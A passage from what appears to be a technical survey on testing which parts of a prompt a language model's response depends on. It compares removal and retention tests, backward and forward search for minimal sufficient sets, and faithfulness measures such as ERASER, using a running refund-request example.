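$$\max_{|R|=k}\; \big[\,p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{N\setminus R})\,\big]$$

Here x is the full prompt and $x_{N\setminus R}$ is the prompt with the tokens in R masked. There are usually too many groups to try them all, so JoPA uses a guided random search:

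1. It computes once, for the full prompt, how strongly the probability of the response reacts to a slight change in each token's mask. This is the token's gradient.
2. It masks the k tokens with the largest gradients.
3. It picks one masked and one unmasked token at random, favouring large gradients, and swaps them.
4. It keeps the swap if the original response becomes less probable, and otherwise undoes it. It then repeats steps 3 and 4.

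The team tested the method on two models from 2023, using about 110 prompts from each of three datasets. They compared it with random masking and with Captum, a software library that scores tokens by removing them one at a time. The table shows the probability of the original response after masking three tokens, as a fraction of its probability under the full prompt. Lower values mean the masked tokens mattered more.

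| Model and prompts | Random tokens | Single removals (Captum) | JoPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, instructions | 0.842 | 0.602 | 0.549 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, technology news | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.604 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, counselling questions | 0.958 | 0.760 | 0.710 |
| Vicuna 7B, instructions | 0.891 | 0.654 | 0.589 |
| Vicuna 7B, technology news | 0.891 | 0.376 | 0.317 |
| Vicuna 7B, counselling questions | 0.972 | 0.811 | 0.783 |

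JoPA did better in every row, but by a wide margin only for LLaMA-2 on the news items. It had an advantage on this measure because its search minimises the same probability. When the models wrote new responses to the masked prompts, JoPA's masking changed the meaning of the responses more than Captum's did. The difference was 0.04 to 0.06 on a similarity scale for LLaMA-2, but at most 0.01 for Vicuna.

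In one of the team's cases, a prompt about publishing a book, the words "publish" and "publishing" were redundant with each other. Masking either one alone left the response much the same, but masking both changed it substantially.

JoPA always returns k tokens, even if fewer would do, so its result may not be a minimal breaking set. If the parts were the four refund sentences and k were 2, masking {A, B}, {A, D} or {B, D} would lower the rate to 10%, and the search could return any of these sets. For {A, D} and {B, D}, though, masking D alone would have the same effect. The search can also miss redundant parts in a long prompt. If it starts with neither A nor B masked, it has to swap them in one at a time, and masking just one of them hardly lowers the probability. Computing gradients also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

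### Copies of a fact in long documents

More recent work measures how often single removals miss something that joint removal finds. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long documents with charts and tables. One question was what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92%, appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7 and in another chart and sentence on page 34. In a test sample from one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the locations the benchmark lists as evidence. In a larger sample, 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports did.

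The team gave four models six-page extracts that always included a copy. For the questions each model answered correctly, they covered the listed evidence with grey boxes (or replaced it with "[masked]" for the text-only model, Qwen3-4B) and asked again. They then repeated this with every known copy covered.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct without the listed evidence | Still correct without any known copy | Lost only when all copies were gone |
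|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% |

For roughly half of these answers, a single removal would have wrongly suggested that the answer didn't depend on the fact. The amount of covered text doesn't explain this, since covering random lines of the same area changed only 4% to 10% of answers. The samples are small, and the team chose questions whose facts appeared more than once, so the percentages don't apply to prompts in general.

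Some answers stayed the same even after the joint removal because the value was still visible in a figure or logo. The last column may therefore understate how often single removals give misleading results.

Joint removal also can't show which copy a model used. Yuan and colleagues distinguish whether an answer needs one region of the document, whether it depends on the fact, and which region the model took it from. Covering one region tests only whether the answer needs that region, and covering all the copies tests whether it depends on the fact. In the refund request, removing A, B or both gives the same rates whether the model relied on the customer's sentence or the courier's.

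### What the task requires

The model may not depend on a part that the task requires, even when the prompt contains it only once. Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tested this in *Load-Bearing Context* with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives an average of 16 phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations and asks the solver to translate new ones. The examples are supposed to contain everything the solver needs.

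To find which examples are needed to solve a puzzle, Majmudar and Filatova looked for words that occur in only one example and also in a question or its official answer. In a puzzle about the Pali language, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions require it. By this criterion, 46 of the puzzles had at least one example that a question depended on, and seven had none. The criterion is approximate, because a solver may be able to work out a missing word from related forms.

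They made two versions of each puzzle, one without a randomly chosen example and one without the example whose removal would affect the most questions. The instructions were to use only the information provided and to answer "N/A" when it was insufficient. The table shows the average share of correct answers, with abstentions counted as wrong. The last column is the number of altered puzzles, out of 106, on which a model abstained or gave no output although it had answered the original.

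| Model | Original | Random example deleted | Most needed example deleted | New abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.425 | 0.407 | 0.406 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.241 | 0.293 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.662 | 2 |

Only Gemini's decline after the targeted deletion was statistically significant. The averages understate the effect of deleting information because each deletion affects only some of a puzzle's questions, and the models can still answer the rest. Claude abstained 10 times after random deletions and 11 times after targeted ones, so its abstentions were not a response to the missing information.

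The results for single puzzles are more striking but harder to interpret. Gemini also judged whether the original answers still followed from each altered puzzle. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, it scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.7 to 0.9. Majmudar and Filatova suggest that the models may have seen the published puzzles in training or inferred the answers in some other way.

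Part of this could be due to chance, because each model attempted each version only once. Gemini's score on another puzzle fell from 1.0 to 0.6 after a deletion that it had judged harmless, so large changes occurred in both directions. Gemini also scored zero both times on one of the 21 puzzles, which doesn't show that it could do without the example.

A removal test measures what the model's answer depends on, which may differ from what a correct answer requires. If the shop's policy required the courier's confirmation (B) for every refund, removing B would show that the model doesn't follow the policy, because it still answers REFUND.

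### The cost of testing groups

A prompt with 50 parts has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. At 100 runs per altered prompt, removing each part alone takes 5,000 runs, removing each pair takes 122,500, and removing each triple takes nearly two million. Testing more combinations also produces more false positives. If none of the pairs mattered and the investigator tested each at the 5% level, about 61 would appear to have an effect.

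*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents a way to estimate the drop from removing each part on its own. If the model has a property the paper calls stability, the number of model calls depends on how much error the investigator accepts, not on the number of parts. This saves model calls on long prompts but doesn't help with redundancy, because even the exact drop for a redundant part is close to zero.

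To find redundant parts, the investigator has to choose which parts to remove together. One option is to group them by meaning, such as every sentence that says the parcel is missing. Yuan and colleagues automated this grouping. A model writes down the fact that a region contains, a text search finds other passages that might state it, and the model checks each one. For the three smaller models, removing the resulting groups lowered the share of surviving answers from 76–86% to 32–38%. Removing the copies that Claude had marked beforehand as the study's annotator, in blocks of similar size, lowered it to 20–24%. A simpler rule of removing every block containing the key words or numbers had at least as much effect, but it covered three times the area and changed more answers to questions whose facts had no copies.

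Splitting the prompt in halves requires no judgement about meaning. The investigator removes one half and, if the response disappears, divides that half again. In the refund request, removing {A, B} breaks the response but removing either sentence alone does not, so halving finds {A, B}. But it misses D, because removing C along with D lifts the freeze and restores the refund. Removing sentences one at a time finds D, so it is worth using both methods.

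Halving can also miss redundant parts that fall into different halves. In a random split of 50 parts, any given pair has a 49% chance of landing in the same half. With five random splits, the pair has about a 97% chance of landing in the same half at least once.

When removing a large group makes the response disappear, the investigator can narrow the group down by putting its parts back one at a time. If the response returns, the investigator removes that part again; otherwise the part stays. Suppose the investigator removes all four refund sentences and puts them back in the order A, B, C, D. A and B each bring REFUND back, but C and D do not, so the result is {A, B}, the sentences left out. In the order C, A, B, D, only D brings REFUND back, so the result is {D}.

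For 50 parts, one pass takes 50 prompts and gives one breaking set. If v is monotone, that set is minimal. If not, some of its proper subsets might also break the response, so the investigator needs to test those too.

### What a null result means

Suppose the model answers REFUND in 90 of 100 runs with the full prompt and in 90 of 100 without A. The 95% confidence interval for the drop extends about 8 percentage points either side of zero, so deleting A while keeping B, C and D probably didn't lower the REFUND rate by more than 8 points. With 20 runs of each prompt, the limit would be about 19 points.

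Despite this result, the model may have used A, and the refund may have depended on the parcel being lost. If removing a whole group has no effect, that is stronger evidence that the response didn't depend on the information in it, but the same information may still be elsewhere in the prompt or in what the model learned in training. For a factual question, the investigator can test whether it came from training by asking the question without the document. If the model gives the same answer, it may have learned the fact in training or be guessing. If the answer changes, something left in the prompt after the removal was probably supporting the original answer.

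## Testing which parts produce the response on their own

In a retention test, the investigator removes every removable part of the prompt and measures the response rate on what is left, v(∅). The investigator then puts each part i back on its own, measures again and records the rise, v({i}) − v(∅). Like a leave-one-out test, this takes n + 1 measurements for n parts. Some responses need several parts together, so the investigator also has to search for small sets of parts that produce the response.

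In the refund request, the empty prompt gives REFUND 10% of the time. The table compares the results with those of the leave-one-out test.

| Sentence | REFUND rate with only this sentence | Rise from the empty prompt | Drop when removed from the full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 90% | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| D | 10% | 0 | 0.8 |

The two tests give opposite results for A, B and D. If the shop ran only the retention test, it would learn that one report of a lost parcel is enough for a refund, but not that the refund in the full prompt depended on the exemption.

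A retention test covers only prompts made by deleting text from the original. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) say that such a test measures "deletion sufficiency". Some set of parts always has this property, because the whole input does. Their stricter kind of sufficiency requires the same result for every input that contains the set. The review "great" is positive, but "not great" contains the same word and is negative, so "great" isn't sufficient in the strict sense even when it is the entire review. The team found such conflicts in nine of the ten datasets they checked, which covered molecules, proteins, peptides and sentiment-labelled text.

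Robustly sufficient sets like {A, D} have the same limit. Adding a fifth sentence, such as "We have already refunded this order", might still change the answer to HOLD.

### The score of the empty prompt

A part's sufficiency doesn't explain the response if the model already gives that response to the empty prompt. If the model answered REFUND 90% of the time when given only the shop's instruction, even "I ordered it on a Tuesday" would probably pass the retention test.

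Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, search for small sets of input features that are sufficient for a model's decision. The search returns nothing if the model reaches the decision even with the whole input masked. They regard such a decision as a default, which is hard to trace to anything in one particular input. With a prompt, the default may still have an explanation, because it could come from the fixed instruction. The investigator can test this by making the instruction removable too and running the test again.

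Measuring the baseline is better than assuming it. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions might give each answer half the time or nearly always answer yes. In *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers* (2022), Newcomb and Kalita removed everything from arithmetic problems except the placeholders for the numbers. An older neural network still solved 12.2% of the problems in one dataset and 17.1% in another. Newcomb and Kalita could not easily calculate what random guessing would score, because some problems combine several operations.

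### Adding parts until the response appears

One way to find a sufficient set is to build it up from nothing. Vafa and colleagues do this with a procedure they call greedy rationalization, which explains a single predicted token:

1. Start with no tokens from the context.
2. Add each available token in turn and record the probability of the original output.
3. Keep the token that gives the highest probability.
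4. Stop if the original output is now the model's top prediction. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

In the paper's illustration, the output is "bark" and the set so far contains only "dogs". The probability of "bark" is 0.04 if the search adds "The", 0.03 if it adds "and", 0.13 if it adds "hungry" and 0.41 if it adds "loud", so it keeps "loud".

The stopping rule requires only that the original output be the most probable one, however low its probability. The selected text can therefore reproduce the output with a much lower probability than the full text gave it. In the refund request, which has only two possible answers, the original answer needs a rate above 50%. The search tries the four sentences, finds that A and B tie at 90%, picks one of them and stops without revealing that D matters.

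Vafa and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, which they had first fine-tuned to handle incomplete text. In one prompt, a traveller lands in Japan and later mentions "staying in the capital", and the model has to supply "Tokyo". An irrelevant sentence about a dream comes in between. For 40 such prompts, they also found the shortest sufficient set by exhaustive search. The greedy sets were 1.2 times as long as the shortest ones on average, while sets built by adding tokens in the order of their gradient or attention scores were 2.6 to 7.4 times as long as the shortest.

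The greedy sets always included the word that determined the answer, such as "Japan", but 57% also included at least one token from the irrelevant sentence. This may be because the search never removes a token, so an early choice stays even if later additions make it unnecessary.

Forward addition always ends with a sufficient set, since at worst it puts back the whole prompt. If v is monotone, that set is also robustly sufficient, because keeping more parts can't lower the score. But it may not be minimal. Suppose C stays in every prompt and the customer adds "I ordered it on a Tuesday". The score is now monotone in the other sentences, and REFUND requires D together with A or B. At first, no single addition raises the rate above 10%, so the search picks at random. It may add the Tuesday sentence, then A, and then D, which brings the refund back. The resulting set would still be sufficient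 without the Tuesday sentence.

### Deleting parts while the response remains

Backward deletion starts with the full prompt. In each round, the investigator tries removing each remaining part separately, then deletes the one whose loss lowers the score least. The search ends when any further deletion would make the response disappear. In the example with C fixed, the investigator would delete the Tuesday sentence and either A or B, leaving {A, D} or {B, D}. Because A and D are both present at the start, the search can detect that the response depends on the two together, which forward addition can't do until one of them has been added.

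The set the search returns is always sufficient, and removing any single part from it loses the response. If v is monotone, the set is also minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it is sufficient. If one were, adding parts to it couldn't lower the score, so the returned set minus one part would also be sufficient, and the search would have deleted that part. This argument fails if v is not monotone.

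A minimal set may not be the smallest one. If the customer's claim took up two sentences and the model needed both, backward deletion could end with those two instead of the courier's one. Vafa and colleagues point out that finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For robustly sufficient sets, *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work that found the problem NP-hard for decision trees and harder still for neural networks. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) tested neural additive models, which add up separate functions of single features or small groups, and a method with guarantees often found much smaller sets than standard greedy methods did.

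The two searches also require different numbers of altered prompts. To find a set of three parts in a prompt of 50, forward addition runs 147 and backward deletion about 1,270. A faster form of backward deletion goes through the parts once in a fixed order and deletes each one if the remaining parts still produce the response. It runs only 50 altered prompts, and its result is also minimal if v is monotone, because a part that couldn't be deleted earlier can't become removable after further deletions.

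Because of sampling noise, both searches tend to select sets that scored well by luck. With 20 runs per prompt and a threshold of 50%, a set with a true rate of 45% passes 41% of the time. If a search tests six such sets, at least one passes about 96% of the time. Investigators should therefore test the final set again with fresh runs.

### Input reduction and its nonsensical remainders

Feng, Wallace and colleagues made influential use of backward deletion before today's chat models existed. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), they repeatedly removed the word that seemed least important for as long as the model's answer stayed the same, and called this input reduction. They kept several candidate deletions open at each step to find the shortest possible remainder.

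The researchers used three tasks, each with its own specialised model. In SQuAD, the model answers a question from a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. The researchers shortened only the question or hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or image complete. On average, 2.27 words remained in the SQuAD questions, 1.50 in the SNLI hypotheses and 2.30 in the VQA questions.

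| Task | Original text | Remainder | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | What did Tesla spend Astor's money on? | did | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| SNLI | Two man is dancing on the street | dancing | 0.977 | 0.706 |
| VQA | What color is the flower? | flower? | 0.827 | 0.819 |

In the SNLI example, the premise describes a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the model still predicted a contradiction when only "dancing" remained. Across whole datasets, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

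Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers the same tasks, using 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly. One group saw the originals and another saw the remainders. In a separate test, workers saw the original and chose between two shortened versions, one produced by input reduction and one by removing words at random.

| Task | Human score on originals | Human score on remainders | Chose the remainder over random words |
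|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9% |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6% |

People could no longer do most of the tasks, and except in VQA they had little preference for the remainders over random words.

These results have two possible explanations. The model may rely on the remainder and ignore most of the question. Or it may behave normally on full questions, and answer "did" as it does only because that input is unlike anything in its training.

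One of the researchers' examples supports the view that the model ignores important words. A paragraph names the practice grounds of two football teams, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction removed "Broncos" first. The model gave the same answer with about the same confidence, although nothing in the question now identified the team. The rest of the question was still nearly intact, so a strange input is unlikely to explain the result.

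For the later deletions, Feng and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is overconfident on the words that remain. They compare these remainders to "rubbish examples", meaningless inputs that a network classifies with high confidence because it was never trained to be uncertain about them. When they fine-tuned the models to be uncertain on the remainders, accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed, but the average remainder grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. So a model can perform about as well on full inputs and yet need more words to keep its answer. This doesn't settle what the original models used, though, because fine-tuning may also have changed how they process full inputs.

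An empty-question baseline would help to show whether the SQuAD model's answer depends on "did" or only on the paragraph. If the model also answered "Colorado Springs experiments" when given no question, the answer would come from the paragraph. In Newcomb and Kalita's arithmetic study, input reduction removed 62.3% of the words on average before the solver gave a wrong answer. On the same dataset, the solver got only 12.2% of problems right from the number placeholders alone, so the remaining words contributed to its correct answers.

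### Pruned prompts in newer language models

More recent experiments test whether language models can also produce the same response without much of their input. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that an algorithm had written by swapping tokens until a model produced a chosen continuation. These prompts look like gibberish. One contains the words "panels accidentally have feather 517 chant collectively", and the model continues with ", as if they were a single bird."

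The team pruned 208 of these prompts, each ten tokens long, with Pythia-6.9B, an open model. They tried deleting each token and kept a deletion only if the continuation stayed exactly the same. When several deletions qualified, they chose one at random. They could shorten 73.2% of the prompts, and those lost 2.6 tokens on average. They could almost never remove the last token. On five other models, the share of prompts they could shorten ranged from 27% to 86%.

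Ordinary text was more compressible. When the team applied the same procedure to Wikipedia passages averaging 39 tokens, they could shorten over 99.5% of them and removed 61% of the tokens on average. The remainders often read like telegrams or lists of unconnected words. This makes it less likely that strange remainders are only a flaw of the 2018 classifiers. It also suggests that the remaining tokens carry real information, because a model could easily repeat one of three labels by default but is unlikely to produce the same eight-token continuation that way.

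But a token that the search can't delete may contribute little meaning. The team tried replacing each token in the pruned machine-generated prompts with each of 10,000 common tokens. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one replacement left the continuation unchanged, and half of all tokens had more than about 15 such replacements. In the prompt about the bird, deleting "Several" changed the continuation, but replacing it with "Accordingly" did not. An investigator who wants to know whether the content of a part matters should therefore try replacing it as well as deleting it.

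These were mostly base models, which continue text and aren't trained to follow instructions, and the largest had 12 billion parameters. The one instruction-tuned model had the fewest machine-generated prompts that the team could shorten. The percentages may therefore be different for current chat models.

### Minimal cores in reasoning traces

In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) apply backward deletion to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They keep the question fixed and treat the written steps as the parts. The response is the answer the model gave after the full reasoning, whether or not it was correct. They tested four models (GPT-5, Qwen3-32B and two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1) on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning.

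The average trace had 9.9 steps. Backward deletion removed 46% of them, and the shortened traces still gave the original answer in 86% of cases. It removed the most steps, 61%, from GPT-5's traces on grade-school arithmetic, and only 34% from the smallest model's traces on competition problems. The result depended on which steps were removed. On four of the benchmarks, removing about half the steps by backward deletion preserved 79% of the answers, while removing half at random preserved 47%.

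The share of steps that can be removed depends on what counts as the same response. It fell from 46% to between 34% and 39% when Chowdhury and Manocha also required the probabilities of the possible answers to stay similar. The share also depends on the size of the parts. It was 51% for sentences and 33% for paragraphs.

There are two reasons for caution about these figures. First, the algorithm deletes a step only if the answer stays the same, so the final set of steps should always preserve the answer, but 14% of final sets don't, and the paper doesn't explain why. Variation between runs might be the cause, which a fresh test of the final set would reveal. Second, one table reports results for Llama-3.3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B, which are missing from the paper's list of models.

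A set of steps may also be sufficient without revealing much about the reasoning. In one example, the problem gives a + b = 10 and ab = 21 and asks for a² + b². Of the six steps, one derives the answer, 58, and another checks it by computing 3² + 7² = 58. The model might copy the answer from either step alone. A retention test would then correctly identify that step as sufficient, but it wouldn't show how the model worked out the answer. The random deletions don't address this, because they leave half the steps in place. The investigator would need to measure how often the model reaches the same answer with no steps and with only the steps that don't state it.

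### Several sufficient sets for one response

A prompt can have several minimal sufficient sets whenever one part can substitute for another. The refund request has two, {A} and {B}. The number can grow quickly. If a response needs two facts and the prompt states each of them three times, any copy of one fact is sufficient together with any copy of the other, so there are nine minimal sets.

A search that reports only one minimal sufficient set can mislead. If it returns {A}, the shop may conclude that the model pays out on the customer's word, regardless of what the courier says. If it returns {B}, the shop may conclude that the model requires the courier's confirmation. Both sets are sufficient, and which one the search returns depends on how it breaks ties. Other kinds of model have the same problem. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) shows two different minimal sets for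 a single prediction. The problem also arises for circuits, the groups of components inside a network that can produce a behaviour, and *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to recover all the minimal circuits.

Carter and colleagues look for further sets by masking the one they have found and searching again. They repeat this until the rest of the input no longer produces the decision. In the refund request, the steps are:

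1. Search the full prompt and find {A}.
2. Remove A. The prompt {B, C, D} still gives REFUND 90% of the time, so search it and find {B}.
3. Remove B as well. The rate for {C, D} is 10%, so stop.

The team used the method on a network that rated beers from written reviews. In one review that the network rated highly for aroma, the method found three sets of words, each of which was enough on its own to produce the high rating. The review lists vanilla, bourbon and maple syrup twice, so it isn't surprising that the network didn't need all of the praise.

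Because each search leaves out everything found so far, this method can't find sets that overlap. If C is again fixed in the prompt, the minimal sufficient sets are {A, D} and {B, D}. If the search finds {A, D} first and removes both sentences, B can't bring the refund back without D, so the method misses {B, D}.

To find overlapping sets, the investigator can remove the members of a known set one at a time. Any other minimal set must lack at least one of them, because a set that contained them all wouldn't be minimal. Removing A and searching again finds {B, D}. Removing D makes the refund disappear, so every sufficient set must contain D. If v is monotone, repeating this for each new set finds all the minimal sufficient sets. But the number of searches can grow exponentially, so the investigator may have to stop early in a long prompt and describe the list as incomplete.

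## Reading the two tests together

The removal test and the retention test together have four possible outcomes for a part of the prompt. The table lists the conclusion that each outcome supports.

| When the part is removed | When only the part is kept | What this supports | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response disappears | Response appears | The response depended on the part, which needed no other removable part | A, if the prompt had contained only A and D |
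| Response disappears | No response | The response depended on the part in combination with others | D |
| Response remains | Response appears | The part is enough, but so are the other parts without it | A and B |
| Response remains | No response | The part is neither needed in the full prompt nor enough alone | C |

If v is monotone, a part that is both necessary and sufficient explains the response completely, because the response is present exactly when the part is. Adding other parts to it can't lower the score, and removing more from a prompt that lacks it can't raise the score.

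If v is not monotone, other parts may matter too. Suppose the refund request had contained only A, C and D. A would then be both necessary and sufficient, but removing D would also prevent the refund, because the freeze in C would apply. An explanation based only on A, the customer's claim, would omit the exemption in D.

### Parts that fail both tests

An irrelevant sentence such as "I ordered it on a Tuesday" fails both tests, but so do some sentences that affect the response, such as C. A part can also fail both tests because it only works together with a second part and a third part can replace it. For example, if C stays in every prompt, A can't bring about a refund without D, and removing A makes no difference while B is there.

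The tests miss these effects because each test covers only one context for the part. An investigator could add C to any of eight combinations of A, B and D. The retention test adds it to the empty prompt, and the removal test compares {A, B, D} with and without it. C makes no difference in either case, but it changes the response from REFUND to HOLD when added to {A}, {B} or {A, B}.

To show that a part never matters, an investigator must test it with all 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the other parts. Two quicker checks work in the examples above: adding the part to each known sufficient set, and removing it together with its likely substitutes.

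*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) sorts features of a text by their probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. The word "not", for example, can be necessary for the label "contradiction" without being sufficient for it. The paper describes features that score low on both as irrelevant to the prediction. As C shows, one removal test and one retention test aren't enough to establish that a feature is irrelevant.

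*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature as relevant if it occurs in at least one explanation and necessary if it occurs in every one. An explanation here is a minimal set of features that is robustly sufficient for the prediction. For the refund, these sets are {A, D} and {B, D}. A, B and D are therefore relevant, and D is also necessary because both sets contain it.

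C belongs to neither set, so it would count as irrelevant under the definition in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023). This is correct in the narrow sense that C can't change the answer once A and D are in the prompt, but someone deciding whether to delete D would still need to know about C.

### Averaging over many altered inputs

An early study of text classifiers measured both properties in many contexts instead of one. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, give each word two scores:

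1. They mask random groups of words. To measure a word's necessity, they use groups that include it. To measure its sufficiency, they use groups that leave it in place.
2. A language model fills each gap with new text of one to seven tokens. "I hate women" might become "I hate surprises".
3. The classifier labels the altered texts. A word's necessity is the share of texts in which the label changes. Its sufficiency is based on how often the original label remains, compared with a baseline.

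Both scores are weighted averages. The necessity score weights a text with k altered words in proportion to 1/k, so texts with only one or two altered words count most. The sufficiency score gives the most weight to texts that keep few of the original words. The team generated about 100 altered texts per word. They trained the gap-filling model only on harmless text, because a hateful filler could trigger the label by itself.

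Averaging can detect redundancy that single removals miss. Suppose we apply the same necessity weights to the refund request, but delete sentences instead of replacing them and use every possible group once. A and B each score 0.51, D scores 0.69 and C scores 0.16. Removing only A or only B has no effect, but each still gets a score of 0.51 because some of the groups contain both.

C's score is misleading, though, because removing C never makes the refund disappear. C gets credit from groups in which A and B are also missing. The same problem may have affected the study's scores. For example, the word "These" in the test sentence "These women disgust me so much" had a necessity of 0.81 for one classifier.

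The study covered six classifiers based on BERT, a language model from 2018. For each of three datasets, the team trained one classifier to detect hate speech and another to detect abusive language in general, which need not target a protected group. The datasets, Founta, Davidson and Vidgen, are named after their lead authors.

The test sentences came from HateCheck, a collection of templates for finding weaknesses in such classifiers. The team measured the necessity and sufficiency of the words for women and Muslims in openly hateful sentences, then checked whether these scores corresponded to errors on other sentences. The table compares sufficiency with how often the classifier wrongly flagged neutral or positive sentences about each group, such as "I live with two [IDENTITY]".

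| Classifier | Sufficiency, women | Wrongly flagged, women | Sufficiency, Muslims | Wrongly flagged, Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

The error rate rises almost in step with sufficiency. If a group's name is nearly enough for the classifier to label a sentence "hateful", it also flags harmless sentences that mention the group.

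Classifiers with low necessity scores should make a different error, flagging hostile sentences that target no protected group. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity scores, 0.54 for women and 0.65 for Muslims. It flagged 72% of insults to individuals and 37% of hostile remarks about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest necessity scores, 0.96 for women and 0.97 for Muslims, and flagged no sentences of either kind.

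Between these extremes the link is looser. The abuse classifiers trained on Davidson and Vidgen had almost the same necessity scores, about 0.82, but the first flagged 28% of insults to individuals and the second flagged 61%. Abuse classifiers are trained to flag such insults, so these are false positives only if someone uses the classifier to detect hate speech.

A single importance score can hide the difference between these errors. SHAP, a widely used method that gives each word one score, rated "Muslims" at 0.39 for the Founta abuse classifier and 0.37 for the Davidson one. The word's sufficiency scores were further apart, at 0.82 for Founta and 0.41 for Davidson. The Founta classifier wrongly flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims, and the Davidson classifier wrongly flagged 22%.

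### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency in ERASER

The two tests also serve to grade explanations. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, published a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. To check whether a model relied on the words an explanation picks out, they proposed two measures. If E is the set of parts in the explanation and v is the probability of the model's original prediction, then

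$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(N) - v(N\setminus E)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = v(N) - v(E)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop from removing the explanation, so high values are good. Sufficiency is the drop from keeping only the explanation, so low values are good. Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency, so readers need to check the sign before comparing results.

| Explanation E | Rate with only E | Rate without E | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
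|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| D | 10% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A, B | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 0 |
| A, D | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 0 |
| C, D | 10% | 90% | 0 | 0.8 |
| A, B, C, D | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 0 |

A scores zero on comprehensiveness because B still leads the model to the same response when A is removed. A gets the best possible score on sufficiency, although it leaves out the exemption that the refund depended on. The sufficiency score also doesn't depend on how the model responds to an empty prompt, so any explanation would score well if the model gave the response by default.

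Neither measure penalises an explanation for including unnecessary parts of the prompt, and the whole prompt scores as well as any explanation. Comparisons are therefore fair only between explanations of similar length. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues select as many top-scoring tokens as human annotators marked on average. They also report each measure averaged over explanations made of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

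Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the measures can also rank two explanations of the same output in opposite order. For example, sufficiency favours A and comprehensiveness favours D. In DeYoung and colleagues' results for film reviews, gradient scores did slightly better than attention scores on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) but slightly worse on sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097).

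Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between such measures depends on the claim being tested, so it is not a neutral technical decision. Comprehensiveness tests a claim like "Without this sentence, the shop would have held the refund," while sufficiency tests one like "This sentence was enough for a refund."

Good scores on both measures may still provide little evidence about normal use. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built a wrapper around BERT classifiers that detects whether a text is complete, contains only the explanation or lacks it. For complete texts, the wrapper returns the classifier's normal output. Otherwise, it returns whatever probability gives the best score. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the explanations or the accuracy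 on complete reviews.

Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives v(E) − v(N \ E), which depends only on how the model handles incomplete texts. Randomly chosen words scored 0.77 on this measure with the wrapper, while the best real method scored 0.37 without it. Nobody is likely to wrap a chat model this way, but a model could handle incomplete text differently from full text without anyone intending it.

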